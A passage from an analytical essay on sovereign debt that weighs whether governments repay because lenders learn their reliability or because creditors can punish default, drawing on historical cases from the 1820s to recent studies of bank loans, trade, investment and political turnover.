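A government's choice of bank could also reveal its type. In 1823 Rothschild offered to issue Portugal's bonds at 73, while Goldschmidt, a less prestigious bank, offered 87. Portugal took the higher price. Goldschmidt had to buy many of the bonds to hold their price up, and it failed in February 1826. Portugal stopped paying in 1828. Flandreau and Flores think that a good borrower with a longer horizon would have accepted Rothschild's stricter offer to get cheaper loans and support later on. If so, investors could learn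 something about a borrower from which bank issued its bonds, even if the bank had no special knowledge of the borrower.

The two accounts differ on what makes governments pay. For Tomz, many lenders each act on their own beliefs. In *Bonds and Brands*, one dominant bank can suspend a government's access to the market, which is close to the repeat-play version of punishment. The usual objection to that version, that lenders are too scattered to act together, does not apply when one lender controls who can borrow on good terms.

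### What the financial press wrote

Yields show how much lenders charged but not why. To learn their reasons, Tomz used content analysis, systematically sorting and counting the arguments in texts by investors and financial writers. These investors and writers judged governments by their records and by the conditions in which the governments had paid or defaulted. Tomz found little sign that they relied on threats. If lenders had mainly been enforcing a boycott, one would expect more appeals to solidarity.

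Silence about threats is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody needs to discuss a threat that everyone takes for granted. Writers may also have had their own motives for making the arguments they did. Flandreau and Flores report that in the 1820s sellers of bonds paid journalists for favourable coverage, and that in 1826 someone hired the young Benjamin Disraeli to argue that prices had not collapsed. A paid article is still useful evidence to some extent, since its author presumably chose arguments to persuade investors, but it does not show what any investor believed.

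*Bonds and Brands* cites James Riley's history of the Amsterdam market, in which investors looked at the banks handling the loans because they knew too little to screen the borrowers. In 1790 an insider wrote that investors trusted some banks more than others because those banks took care to offer only solid loans. In April 1822 the arrival of an unusual number of Rothschild couriers in Frankfurt caused a small crash. A premium on new borrowers in Amsterdam may therefore partly reflect which banks were willing to handle them.

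### Lenders who seemed to ignore history

Before Tomz, several economists had concluded that creditors paid little attention to past defaults. They included Peter Lindert and Peter Morton, and Barry Eichengreen and Richard Portes. Tomz replies that these economists expected the average default to have too large an effect, since lenders learn little from a default that they saw coming or that hard times explain.

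The earlier three-type example gives a sense of the size of the effect. If lenders are 90% sure that each government in a group is a fair-weather, we can compare the price of a $100 promise from those that pay with the price from those that default.

| | After a payment | After a default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a slump | $80 | $75 | $5 |
| In good times | $78 | $60 | $18 |

Researchers could easily miss the smaller difference. Suppose prices also vary between countries by about $10 for unrelated reasons, and a researcher compares 15 defaulters with 15 payers. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how far chance alone is likely to move it, is then about $3.70. Chance could well produce a difference of $5, but not one of $18. Since many defaults happen together in world slumps, a study that doesn't separate types of default may find almost no difference even when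 every lender is learning correctly.

Old defaults should matter even less. Şule Özler found that defaults in the 1930s did not substantially raise the cost of borrowing in the 1970s. If a country has a 5% chance each year of getting a new type of government through political change, the chance that its 1935 type lasts until 1975 is only 13%. The $5 difference would have shrunk to about 60 cents.

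The two decades after the Second World War are a poor test for another reason. Hardly any government borrowed from private lenders abroad, whatever its repayment record, so researchers who found defaulters and payers in the same position had little lending to compare.

The results also depend on how researchers measure access to credit. Graf von Luckner and Horn (2025) assembled all 54,881 loans and bonds that 120 emerging and developing economies had taken from private foreign creditors since 1970. Governments almost always kept some access to the market, even while in default, but defaulters borrowed from fewer creditors, and their new credit fell by more than 50% for over a decade. A researcher who checked only whether defaulters could borrow would miss this decline. It lasted much longer than earlier studies suggested, though it could reflect either caution or punishment by lenders.

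Tomz's answer is therefore plausible, but a small reaction fits the theory if lenders expected the default, if they excused it, or if it happened long ago. Because the theory can explain a small reaction in so many ways, it also needs cases in which it predicts a large one.

### The Depression as a test

Most Latin American governments defaulted in the 1930s. The slump was so severe that a default was not very surprising, but continued payment was. In the example, lenders would pay $76 before a slump for the promise of a supposed fair-weather borrower. A default lowers this price by less than $2, while a payment raises it by more than $3. For a supposed stalwart, default has the larger effect, cutting the price from $88 to $72.

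Tomz argues that lenders in the 1930s drew distinctions of this kind, forgiving defaults they had expected and thinking better of governments that paid unexpectedly. Argentina, the best-known payer, kept up payments on its national debt while its neighbours stopped, and in 1936 and 1937 it replaced many of its dollar bonds with new ones at lower interest. Interest rates were falling generally, so not all of the saving was a reward for good conduct. But Argentina could sell new bonds in New York, while governments in default generally could not.

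Argentina's reward was brief because private lending to all governments soon dried up. This bad luck is not evidence against learning, but a finance minister who saw it might still have concluded that paying through a slump was a poor investment.

The test also assumes that lenders in the 1920s had formed beliefs about governments. Flandreau and Flores quote reports from New York in that decade that people bought foreign bonds "entirely on the faith of the house issuing them". If so, investors began the Depression without firm opinions of many borrowers. A default could then have damaged their trust in the issuing bank more than in the state, and a small change in the state's borrowing terms would not show that investors had forgiven the default.

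### Sorting governments without circular reasoning

Some of Tomz's categories are more vulnerable to hindsight than others. A list of past loans is enough to tell a new borrower from a seasoned one, without looking at the interest rate. Past defaulters in 1872 can also be identified independently, because their defaults came before the yields that Tomz compared. But any record of payments and defaults fits "stalwart", "fair-weather" or "lemon", so these labels can't explain the conduct used to assign them. They are useful only when they predict what a government does next or what lenders charge it next.

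Expectations cause a similar problem. A researcher can use the yield before a default to measure how far lenders expected it, and then check whether an expected default changed the yield less. It will under almost any theory, because bond buyers look ahead and the bonds of a government in obvious trouble fall before it stops paying. This would happen even if lenders knew every government's type perfectly and were only following the news about its economy. A better test compares the terms of new loans after the slump has ended, among governments whose economies have recovered equally well. If those that paid still borrow more cheaply, lenders must have learned something from the payments that they had not learned from the economic figures.

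Some evidence for lasting types does not depend on interest rates. Governments defaulted on foreign debts 248 times between 1820 and the early 2010s. Of 176 borrowers, 69 never defaulted, while Ecuador, Mexico, Uruguay and Venezuela each defaulted at least eight times. If the defaults had fallen at random, with every borrower equally exposed, only about 43 borrowers would never have defaulted, and it would be very unlikely for even one to default eight times. Defaults are clustered partly because some countries have existed and borrowed for much longer than others. Some of the clustering may also come from lasting circumstances, such as dependence on a single export, which can push one government after another into default whatever its character.

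## Tests that separate learning from punishment

Counting punishments is a poor test of the punishment account, because a threat that works does not need to be carried out. If governments pay their debts because they fear warships or a credit embargo, historians will find few of either, just as they would if nobody had ever made such a threat. Governments that did default provide more useful evidence. Researchers can check who reacted, whether those people had lost money themselves, and whether they asked for more than the new risk justified.

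### Warships and foreign control

Creditor governments did sometimes use force. In the winter of 1902–03, Britain and Germany blockaded Venezuela's ports, seized its ships and shelled its harbours, and they lifted the blockade in exchange for repayment. But they were also claiming compensation for foreigners' property losses in Venezuela's civil wars. Tomz argues that such claims, more than unpaid bonds, usually explain why creditor powers sent gunboats. He also searched tens of thousands of newspaper cuttings from 1870 to 1914, collected by the association of British investors in foreign bonds. *(At Least) Four Theories for Sovereign Default* (Eberhardt 2021) reports that the cuttings hardly mention sanctions.

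Mitchener and Weidenmier (2005), in *Supersanctions and Sovereign Debt Repayment*, studied almost the same years and reached a different conclusion. They define a supersanction as military pressure or political control in response to a default, such as foreign officials taking over a government's finances. They consider supersanctions an important and common way of enforcing debts in that period. According to Eberhardt's summary of their results, a defaulter had about a one in three chance of suffering one.

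A one-in-three chance of a sanction is enough to deter a government if the sanction is harsh. A government that would save £3 million by defaulting should pay if it values control over its own finances at more than £9 million, and most governments probably value it far more. So the threat could have deterred default even though, as Tomz points out, most defaulters escaped. One in three is also an average, and the risk varied widely between borrowers. Britain did not shell Mississippi when that state repudiated its bonds in the 1840s, but a small republic that depended on one customs house had good reason to worry.

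Mitchener and Weidenmier estimate that after a supersanction, the chance of default that investors assigned to a country's new bonds fell by more than 60% on average. In the journal version (2010), they add that the country's fiscal discipline improved and that it spent no further time in default. This is good evidence that foreign control gets debts paid, but weaker evidence that fear of it made other governments pay, because testing that requires looking at countries that escaped foreign control.

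When a foreign official collects a state's customs duties, new loans to that state aren't evidence of a better reputation. Investors who know about the arrangement can lend even if they still consider the state an unreliable borrower.

### Who withdraws after a default

The evidence for trade sanctions is weaker, and on this point two of Tomz's main critics, Mitchener and Weidenmier, agree with him. In *How Are Sovereign Debtors Punished?* (2004), they examined nearly 9,000 pairs of trading countries in the decades before 1914 and found that trade between creditor and debtor countries did not generally fall after a default. It fell significantly only where the creditors had also used gunboats.

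There were exceptions later. In 1934 Britain threatened to seize the money that British importers owed to German exporters, and Germany kept paying British holders of two large international loans while it cut payments to American holders. The United States sold more to Germany than it bought, so it could not make the same threat. Argentina is a counterexample from the same decade. Britain was its largest customer, but Argentina kept paying its dollar bonds as well.

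Researchers studying more recent defaults have compared how creditor countries and other countries respond. If the response is punishment, it should come from the countries that lost money. If the default revealed something bad about the government or its economy, all countries should pull back. Fuentes and Saravia (2006), in *Sovereign Defaulters*, summarise two trade studies with different results. Rose found that trade between a defaulter and its creditors fell by about 8% a year for up to 15 years. Martinez and Sandleris also found a decline, but it was not concentrated in trade with the creditors, so it is hard to explain as a sanction.

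Fuentes and Saravia applied the same comparison to foreign direct investment, the money that foreign firms put into factories, mines and other businesses. They dated defaults by debt restructurings at the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments. Investment from the countries that had lost money fell, while investment from other countries did not. This favours punishment as the explanation, because a weak economy should have deterred foreign firms whether or not their own governments had gone unpaid.

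Two other results fit punishment less well. The decline was not clearly larger after a larger default, although creditors trying to deter default would presumably scale the penalty to the loss. Creditor countries also did not seem to block the defaulter's own investments abroad. Some theories require them to do so, because a government that can save abroad has less need of new loans.

Fuentes and Saravia quote a 2006 Argentine newspaper report that suggests how the decline may happen. In it, diplomats explained that firms from their countries could not insure investments in Argentina while its Paris Club debt was unpaid. Withdrawing insurance hurts the defaulter, but an insurer might also do it out of caution, after seeing how the government treats creditors from the insurer's own country. Learning, like punishment, can therefore be specific to one creditor, so the comparison is less decisive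 than it first appears.

### Lenders who gain by joining a boycott

The third explanation Tomz disputes is the collective credit embargo. He attributes defaulters' loss of credit to the caution of individual lenders. But in 1827 the committee of the London Stock Exchange announced that it would not recognise deals in new bonds of governments in default, after Spain had tried to list a new bond while in default on old ones. Tomz finds that almost every defaulter between 1820 and 1870 had to settle before it could raise a new loan, but either investors' caution or the committee's rule could have produced this pattern.

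An exchange can enforce a rule on its members, but lenders without one need another reason to stay together. The best-known such group is the Genoese bankers who lent to Philip II of Spain. Philip stopped payments four times in his 42-year reign and still kept borrowing. Benczur and Ilut cite the economic historians Drelichman and Voth, who argued in *Lending to the Borrower from Hell* (2011) that a coalition of lenders disciplined him by "cheating the cheater", as in Kletzer and Wright's model.

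Suppose the king has stopped paying his Genoese bankers, and an outside banker offers him 100 ducats in return for 110 next year. Once the king has the money, the Genoese can offer to lend to him again if he doesn't repay the outsider. The king accepts because he keeps the 100 ducats and can borrow from the Genoese again. The outsider foresees this and doesn't make the loan. The main objection to boycotts was that lenders would have to give up profitable loans out of loyalty to the group, but here no lender has to.

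The boycott hurt the king because the Genoese also moved his money to his army in Flanders. After he stopped payments in 1575, they held back these transfers, and in 1576 his unpaid troops mutinied and sacked Antwerp. He settled with the bankers the following year, and they resumed lending.

Learning explains this episode poorly. Philip had already stopped payments twice before 1575, so the bankers can hardly have learned much about his character that year, and he was the same king after the settlement as before it. A better argument against punishment is that lenders may have excused some of the stoppages, because the terms of many of his loans depended on events such as the arrival of the silver fleet. But lenders who fully excused a stoppage would have had no reason to leave the army unpaid. The case is strong evidence that lenders can punish, at least when they are a small group providing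 a service the borrower cannot get elsewhere.

### Splitting the spread into risk and penalty

Benczur and Ilut looked for punishment in prices, as a surcharge beyond the expected losses on new loans. Their equation for the spread on a new loan is, in simplified form,

spread = a + b × world interest rate + c × spread on US corporate bonds + λ × expected future default + θ × recent arrears.

Arrears are payments that the country has missed and still owes. The US corporate spread allows for times when lenders dislike all risk more than usual. The coefficient λ is the price of risk, and θ is whatever lenders charge for arrears beyond the risk. The total effect of arrears on the spread is therefore

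θ + λ × (effect of arrears on expected future default).

The second part is learning, and θ is the penalty.

An example with invented numbers shows how to separate learning from punishment. Suppose that countries with small foreign reserves later miss payments worth an additional 10% of their loans, compared with other countries, and pay a spread 0.04 percentage points higher. Reserves should matter to a bank only because they affect the risk, so λ, the price of risk, must be about 0.4. Now suppose that countries with recent arrears later miss payments worth an additional 20% of their loans. At the same λ, they should pay 0.4 × 0.20, or 0.08 points more. If they actually pay 0.73 points more, the other 0.65 points are a penalty.

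Nobody recorded what the banks expected, so Benczur and Ilut inferred it from later arrears. For each country and year, they estimated the arrears that built up on new loans over the next eight years, the average length of a loan. The banks could not have known these outcomes exactly, but Benczur and Ilut assumed they had rational expectations, meaning that they made only mistakes they could not have avoided by using the information they had. If this assumption holds, the part of later arrears that one can predict from instruments, such as reserves, debt and growth at the time of the loan, can stand in for the banks' expectations.

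Benczur and Ilut started with 757 bank loans to 46 developing countries between 1973 and 1981. Averaging by year and dropping incomplete and extreme cases left 154 yearly observations for 36 countries. They analysed year-to-year changes to remove permanent differences between countries.

They estimated λ at 0.41 and θ at 7.3. A country whose arrears equalled 10% of its previous year's new loans would pay a spread 0.73 percentage points higher than its risk justified. But the penalty was only about 0.16 points for a country with more arrears than 95% of the sample, and between 0.3 and 0.7 points for a few countries.

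When Benczur and Ilut left future default out of the equation, the estimated effect of arrears was between about 6 and 8, depending on the method. Adding future default barely changed the estimate. If lenders had only been learning, adding it should have removed most of the effect, so Benczur and Ilut conclude that nearly all of the effect is punishment.

They also calculated whether the penalty was large enough to deter a default. A government that misses a $100 million payment, never makes it up and keeps borrowing the same amount will pay about $7 million more in interest every year. It should prefer to pay the $100 million if it values next year's dollar at more than 93.5 cents today. A value of 89 cents is enough to deter a one-year delay. In Stangebye and Wright's model, the two types value next year at about 90% and 75% of this one. At those values, the penalty would barely be enough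 to deter the patient type from paying late, and it would not deter the impatient type from either paying late or defaulting.

### What would weaken this result

The banks may have systematically overestimated the risk of lending to countries with arrears. θ would then look like a penalty even though the banks believed they were charging a fair price. Benczur and Ilut think this is unlikely, because the debt crisis that began in 1982 brought more defaults than lenders had expected. But banks could have been too optimistic about developing countries as a group and still too pessimistic about the few that were already behind on their payments.

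Another problem is that most of the later arrears in this sample came from one event, the crisis, whereas mistakes average out only over many separate outcomes. If the crisis happened to hit countries with small reserves unusually hard, reserves would be correlated with the banks' mistakes even if every bank had reasoned well in 1978. Researchers would need data from more decades to solve this, since adding countries would not help.

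The sample also has few observations with any recent arrears, only 39 out of 154. Both λ and θ are significant only at the 10% level, and the instruments predict later default weakly, with a test statistic of 4, below the usual rule-of-thumb minimum of 10. The estimate of θ hardly changes when Benczur and Ilut use a different method, which is reassuring. One of their instruments, the number of years in which a country had borrowed, is more doubtful. It is supposed to affect the spread only through risk, but they include it to capture the relationship between a country and its banks, and a bank might well give an old customer a discount.

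The measure of future default may miss some risk, because creditors also lose money when a country reschedules its debts, and Benczur and Ilut had no figures for rescheduling before 1989. If arrears warned banks of such losses, part of θ reflects learning rather than punishment. When Benczur and Ilut ran their method on artificial data in which a default only revealed information, it correctly found no punishment. It performed less well when a default made lenders more averse to risk. A further test could usually detect that problem in the artificial data and found no sign of it in the real data, but it may have little power in a sample this small.

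Benczur and Ilut's test is most seriously limited as a test of Tomz's theory because it studies only year-to-year changes. Over nine years, a lasting disposition is mostly a permanent difference between countries. If banks had long thought of one country as a lemon and charged it an extra point every year, that point would drop out of the calculation. The test can detect learning from new arrears, but it reveals almost nothing about reputations that lenders had already formed. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that banks in the 1970s charged some countries more than a fair price for falling behind, but not that those banks ignored type.

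The banks may have charged the surcharge because they had monopoly power, not because they meant to punish. Benczur and Ilut describe a model by Kovrijnykh and Szentes in which a country that cannot fully repay can borrow only from its existing lender, who has first claim on its money and can charge a monopoly price. The prospect of paying that price would still give the country a reason to repay, so the surcharge fits the punishment account whatever the lender intended.

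### Comparing four theories of default

Eberhardt asked which theory best predicts when governments default. Besides reputation and punishment, the theories cover domestic politics and spillovers from crises abroad. The main analysis covers 102 developing countries between 1970 and 2015, with 141 debt crises. Reputation and spillovers had the largest effects. The measures of punishment were not significant, and leaving them out did not clearly make the predictions worse.

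This apparent support for Tomz rests on measures that match the two accounts poorly. Eberhardt measures the threat of punishment by trade costs, on the theory that a country with high trade costs has more to fear from trade reprisals. That leaves out everything lenders can do on their own, such as refusing new loans or adding a surcharge. Eberhardt acknowledges that threats are hard to measure because they are mostly invisible.

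Eberhardt measures bad reputation as the share of years since 1950 that a country has spent in default. When this share was high, a new crisis was less likely. Eberhardt interprets this as governments becoming more careful once they have a bad reputation. A careful government might be trying to improve lenders' beliefs or to avoid a penalty, so the finding does not distinguish learning from punishment.

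Eberhardt's study is more persuasive about spillovers than about reputation, and it may not even show that governments became careful. Its method effectively compares each country with its own average. If a country defaulted once, in 1990, its share of past years in default was zero before then and positive afterwards, so its only default came when the share was below average. The method would link a bad record to fewer defaults even if nobody cared about reputation. The estimated effect is also implausibly large. A typical increase in the share lowers the yearly chance of a crisis by almost 8 percentage points, when the average chance is only 6%. Of the 174 crises in the full data, 113 were unusually large IMF loans rather than defaults as the rating agency Standard & Poor's defines them, so many of them involved no broken promise to private lenders.

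### Nine months instead of three years

In most models of sovereign debt, the penalty for default is a full embargo on new loans, which is rare in practice. Graf von Luckner and Horn (2025), in *Beyond Market Exclusion*, used loan records to track 1,886 private creditors individually, and counted a country as having access when its debt to any one of them rose. Earlier researchers usually counted a country as shut out until its total debt to private creditors rose again, but that total can fall despite new loans if the country is repaying other creditors faster. Ecuador's total fell for six years in a row around its 1999 default, while it borrowed from one bank after another.

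| | Total debt | Creditor by creditor |
|---|---|---|
| Countries borrowing again within a year of default | 18% | 61% |
| Median time without access | 36 months | 9 months |
| Time by which three quarters had regained access | 132 months | 25 months |

Banks may have made some of these loans to prop up a debtor and protect their old loans, but 45% of defaulters borrowed within a year from a creditor to whom they owed nothing. More than three quarters borrowed again before finally settling the old debt. This is strong evidence against a general embargo and supports Tomz's argument that lenders who lost nothing have little reason to join one.

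More than half of a defaulter's private creditors never lent to it again. Those that did tended to specialise in risky countries. Brazil, which defaulted in 1982, did not regain its earlier standing among lenders until the early 2000s. To separate the effect of default from a bank's own troubles, Graf von Luckner and Horn compared each creditor's lending to the defaulter with its lending to other borrowers in the same year. In this comparison, new credit to the defaulter still fell by more than half.

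In one model, lenders learn whether a government is a commitment type or an opportunist, and each lender has its own minimum level of confidence. After a default, the more cautious lenders leave and the bolder ones stay. The model never produces a complete embargo, because a government that nobody lends to cannot default, which would make it a perfectly safe borrower for the first lender to return.

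The order in which credit returns points towards learning, whereas the facts above could also come from lenders with grudges of different strengths. Lending by existing creditors began to recover after about four years, but total credit was still about 75% below its earlier level after ten, which suggests that new lenders were slow to arrive. If lenders stayed away out of resentment, those who had lost money should have been the last to return. The comparison is imperfect because some of the decline in total credit may reflect worldwide conditions, and researchers cannot observe a lender that considered a country and decided not to lend.

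Prices are less informative. Interest margins rose by only 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a few years after default, which suggests that any surcharge was small. However, Graf von Luckner and Horn could not see fees or collateral, and their data would omit the most expensive offers because no government accepted them.

### Whether learning is strong enough

Even if lenders learn from a default, the worse terms that follow may not be costly enough to prevent it. Alfaro and Kanczuk tested this in 2005 with a model in which lenders cannot see the government's type and charge more once they suspect it is bad. Under a wide range of assumptions, the government always defaulted unless default also reduced national output. Concern for reputation still led some governments to delay default and keep paying through a recession to show that they were the good type.

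A rough calculation shows why the effect is weak. If the worst reputation adds 1.9 percentage points to the spread, as Fourakis estimates, a country with debts of 40% of GDP would pay about 0.76% of GDP more each year than with the best reputation. Over ten years, at an interest rate of 5%, those extra payments have a present value of about 6% of GDP. A default with the average haircut of 37% saves the country almost 15% of GDP. The two sums would be about equal only if the reputation stayed at its worst forever.

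This leaves out the loans that a government with a bad reputation cannot get at all. If it had planned to borrow heavily, losing half its new credit for a decade could cost it more than the higher interest. Alfaro and Kanczuk's result is a good reason to doubt that learning is the whole explanation, but how much it leaves unexplained depends on how much governments need to borrow.

Exclusion does no better. When Graf von Luckner and Horn put their short exclusion times into a standard model, the government could hardly sustain any debt and defaulted most of the time. The model includes a loss of output, but only for as long as the exclusion lasts.

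Some of the missing penalty for default may come from voters. Eberhardt cites Borensztein and Panizza, who counted 19 defaults between 1980 and 2003 with election results from before and after. The ruling parties lost votes in 18 of them, and the median loss was about half of their previous vote share. Defaults usually come with economic crises, for which voters would punish a government anyway, so only part of this loss is a penalty for defaulting. But a finance minister who expects to lose office after a default has a strong reason to repay that does not depend on lenders.

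### Banks, bondholders and courts

Learning and punishment can occur together. A lender may raise the interest rate to cover a risk that a default has revealed, and then add a surcharge because the borrower has no other source of credit. Punishment can also interfere with learning. A harsher penalty leads more of the unreliable governments to pay, so observers learn less from a payment.

Lawsuits combine punishment and learning. Creditors spend millions suing governments whose assets they can rarely seize. The investors who refused Argentina's restructuring offers recovered less than $200 million by seizing assets, but eventually settled for $4.6 billion. Blanchard interviewed lawyers and investors and concluded that creditors often sue to produce information. A court can establish that a government broke its contract, and force it to reveal facts about its finances or about corruption. The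 creditor wants to hurt the government, and the damage comes from the conclusions other lenders and investors draw from this information.

Argentina also suffered a more direct penalty. A New York court barred it from paying the creditors who had accepted its offer unless it also paid those who had refused, which pushed it back into default. Blanchard doubts this will happen often, because the court called the case exceptional and most new bonds no longer contain the wording the court relied on.

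The balance between learning and punishment probably depends on who holds the debt. In the 1970s a few large banks lent to governments together, knew one another and expected to lend again, so they could keep up a surcharge without a rival undercutting it. Bondholders are scattered and can sell at any time, so they would struggle to organise a penalty. Blanchard reads the bond evidence as showing that defaulters pay a premium for risk but do not give investors the excess returns that punishment would produce.

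Graf von Luckner and Horn found that bondholders stay away from defaulters longer than banks do. Banks usually resume lending quickly, while more than half of defaulters issue no new international bond within ten years. If staying away were the punishment, banks should stay away longer because they, unlike bondholders, can coordinate. But a bank that punishes through the interest rate has to keep lending to collect. It can also watch the borrower closely and negotiate special terms. Bondholders can do little of this and have to rely on their opinion of the government, so a bad reputation closes the bond market for longer.

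Some bondholders are large, though. Benczur and Ilut point out that a single investor may hold 5–10% or more of a country's foreign bonds. Such an investor can affect the country's borrowing terms, much as a large bank could in the 1970s.

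## Whose reputation it is and how far it carries

A loan contract binds the state, but a government decides whether to pay, and governments change. The type that bondholders try to infer could belong to a leader, a government, a regime or a whole country. How long a default should count against the borrower depends on which of these it is.

### Leaders, governments and countries

Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, gives an example that doesn't involve lending. Many commentators thought the Bush administration's treatment of detainees at Guantánamo Bay had damaged the United States' reputation for obeying international law. If observers blamed the administration's own views, the next president could repair the damage fairly easily. If they blamed the voters, the repair would take several elections of more moderate leaders. If they blamed a constitution that gives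 presidents wide freedom in wartime, it would take a constitutional change or a long run of restrained presidents.

Researchers have mostly attributed reputations to countries rather than leaders. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, checked 42 prominent works on reputation and found that 69% assigned it to the country and 21% to the leader. In their theory, observers attach a reputation to whoever has the most influence over the decision, because that gives the most accurate forecasts. A dictator's record is mainly evidence about the dictator, while the record of a prime minister constrained by parliament is mainly evidence about the country. "Country" here covers everything that usually outlasts a leader, such as parties, ministries and political habits. Successive leaders may also resemble each other because they come from the same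 schools or social group, in which case one leader's conduct is good evidence about the next.

In August 2014 they tested this on 1,804 American online workers, who read about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B. The researchers randomly varied whether A had stood firm or backed down in earlier disputes, whether the same leader had been in charge, whether A's leader had "complete" or "very little" control over foreign policy, and which country was stronger. Respondents then estimated how likely A was to stand firm this time. Their average estimate was 35% if A had backed down before and 80% if it had stood firm.

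Much of this effect survived a change of leader. Where the leader had complete control, A's past conduct moved the estimate by 51 percentage points if the same leader was still in office and by 28 points, about 55% as much, if a new one had taken over. The 23-point difference was the part attached to the leader personally, and it shrank to 16 points where the leader had very little control. The theory predicts a drop, but 16 points is still a lot for someone who hardly influenced the decision.

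In a second experiment, which described a confrontation between the United States and Iran in detail, the leader's personal part was smaller, at 11 points when the leader had high influence and 5 when the influence was low. The political scientist Danielle Lupton argues in *Reputation for Resolve* that new leaders earn reputations separate from those of their predecessors and their states. Yet in a survey experiment in the book's chapter *How Contextual Factors Influence Leader-Specific Reputations*, the state's reputation influenced how respondents judged a new leader. Respondents in all these experiments judged willingness to stand firm in a dispute, not willingness to repay a loan. The experiments are therefore decent evidence that people divide a reputation between leader and country, but much weaker evidence of how investors would divide it.

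Jonathan Mercer raised a more basic objection in 1996: observers may not be inferring types at all. People can explain conduct by character or by circumstances, and Mercer argued that only the first kind of explanation creates a reputation. A lender who attributes every payment to a good harvest learns nothing about the government's type, however many payments it makes. The best experimental reply comes from Renshon and colleagues. Their respondents knew which country was stronger, and past conduct still moved their estimates by about the same amount whatever the balance of power. In the Iran scenario they had many circumstances to reason from, and a record of standing firm still raised the estimate from 32% to 66%. This answers only part of the objection, because someone who thinks Iran stood firm to protect a lasting interest would also expect it to do so again. The experiments show that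 people forecast from past conduct, but not whether they forecast from character. The difference matters to lenders when circumstances change, because they can't rely in a drought on a forecast based on good harvests.

### How political change weakens a record

The 55% from the experiment can illustrate how a change of leader affects a lender's belief, although nobody has measured the figure for lending. If we apply the 55% to the earlier example of a reliable and an unreliable type, each new leader has a 55% chance of inheriting the predecessor's type and otherwise comes from the same pool as any newcomer.

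| | Belief that the government is reliable | Interest rate that covers the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before the default | 80% | 11.2% |
| After the default, same leader | 29% | 23.3% |
| After one change of leader | 52% | 17.6% |
| After three changes of leader | 71% | 13.1% |

The new leaders have neither paid nor defaulted yet, so the recovery comes entirely from old evidence becoming less informative. Good records lose weight in the same way. Ten payments in a row raise the belief to 97%, and one change of leader lowers it to 89%. Models in which types switch, such as Cole and colleagues' model, rely on the same effect.

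Colombia may be a case of a good record fading. It avoided an explicit default in the 1980s while its neighbours stopped paying. Caselli, Faralli and colleagues estimate that its economy grew faster in that decade than it would have if Colombia had stopped paying too. But when they studied a large "sudden stop", an abrupt halt in foreign lending, they found no lasting gain in reputation. Or the record may never have been very informative. The United States gave Colombia political support that let it rearrange its debts outside the usual IMF programme, so investors could credit Washington for some of Colombia's good conduct.

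Changes of government also affect how much a government cares about its record. Suppose a default saves a country 100 now but costs it 10 a year in extra interest forever. At a discount rate of 5%, the extra interest has a present value of 200, so the country should repay its debt. But a government that expects to leave office in five years, and counts only the interest due before then, puts the cost at 43 and defaults. Brewster argues that treating the state as one long-lived person therefore exaggerates the force of reputation, and that this force also varies with the electoral calendar.

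Brewster adds that a reputation that belongs to the state may be nearly impossible for one government to change. Such a reputation still helps observers predict what the state will do, but it gives the government little reason to behave better. This objection is weaker for loans than for treaties, because the terms a government gets when it needs to borrow this year depend partly on what lenders think of that particular government.

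### What a new regime inherits

Lenders generally expect the new rulers to pay the old government's debts after a revolution, even though those rulers usually insist that they are nothing like the old ones. Lienau (2014), in *It's time we reconsidered the principle that states must always repay their sovereign debt*, asks whether a South Africa led by its black majority should have had to repay what the apartheid governments borrowed. The legal theorist Alexander Sack proposed an exception in 1927. As New Books Network's *Odette Lienau, Rethinking Sovereign Debt* summarises it, a debt is "odious" and should not pass to the new government if the old one incurred it without the people's consent and not for their benefit. Most lenders and governments have rejected the doctrine.

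This dispute stems from different ideas of who the borrower was. Lienau (2007), in *Who is the "Sovereign" in Sovereign Debt?*, contrasts a "realist" conception of sovereignty with a "popular" one. Roughly, the realist conception treats whoever controls the state as the borrower, while the popular one treats the people as the borrower. A new regime that holds the popular view can refuse to repay a dictator's debts and still see itself as keeping its promises.

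How much less lenders should trust a new regime that repudiates a dictator's debts depends on how often reliable regimes do the same. Suppose lenders think a new regime is 80% likely to be reliable, and half of all unreliable regimes would repudiate. If only 10% of reliable regimes would, a repudiation lowers the lenders' estimate to 44%. If 45% would, it lowers the estimate only to 78%. Either pattern could sustain itself. If lenders distrust every regime that repudiates, reliable regimes repay to avoid the distrust, so most regimes that repudiate are unreliable and the distrust is justified. If lenders see repudiating a dictator's debts as normal, reliable regimes can do it without much damage to their reputations, and lenders learn little from it.

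Lienau argues that lenders have moved from a looser custom to a stricter one. After the First World War, the Soviet Union and Costa Rica repudiated debts from earlier regimes, and people have since cited both cases as proof that challenging the rules of the market is futile. But Lienau concludes from the correspondence of banks and governments that new American banks were interested in lending to the Soviet government because they were eager to compete with established European banks. After the Second World War, the World Bank insisted on strict repayment, which suited its own financial needs. Private banks returned to lending in the 1970s mostly in syndicates, so a bank that judged a repudiation differently had little room to act on its judgment. Revolutionary governments in Nicaragua, Iran, the Philippines and South Africa all eventually acknowledged their predecessors' debts.

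We know only that banks were interested in lending, and the United States did not recognise the Soviet government until 1933, so it is hard to know what terms they would have offered. The history is good evidence that lenders can interpret the same repudiation differently, but weaker evidence that a repudiating regime could have borrowed cheaply. If nearly every successor today acknowledges the old debts because the custom is strict, lenders learn much less about a new regime's type from that acknowledgement than they can from a voluntary settlement.

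### A country that can save

The discussion so far has assumed that a government wants a good reputation with lenders because it will need to borrow from them again. Bulow and Rogoff (1988), in *Sovereign Debt*, argue that a country that can save abroad does not need lenders. For example, a country whose harvests alternate between good and bad borrows 100 in every bad year and repays 105 in every good year. One good year, it defaults on the 105, and lenders never lend to it again.

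The country puts 95.24 of the money into a foreign bank at 5% and spends the other 9.76. In the following bad year it withdraws 100, the amount it would have borrowed. In the next good year it owes nothing, so it can again save 95.24 and spend 9.76. Compared with a country that kept its word, it has just as much to spend in bad years and 9.76 more in every good year. Exclusion from credit is therefore no penalty. Lenders can work this out in advance, so they never make the first loan.

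Real harvests are less regular, but the country can also pay in advance for insurance against a failed one. Bulow and Rogoff prove the general result by considering the moment when a country's debt is largest relative to its expected future income. From then on, the money due to lenders would more than pay for equally good insurance. They conclude that loans to small countries depend on creditors' legal rights and other direct sanctions, and that a reputation for repayment adds nothing.

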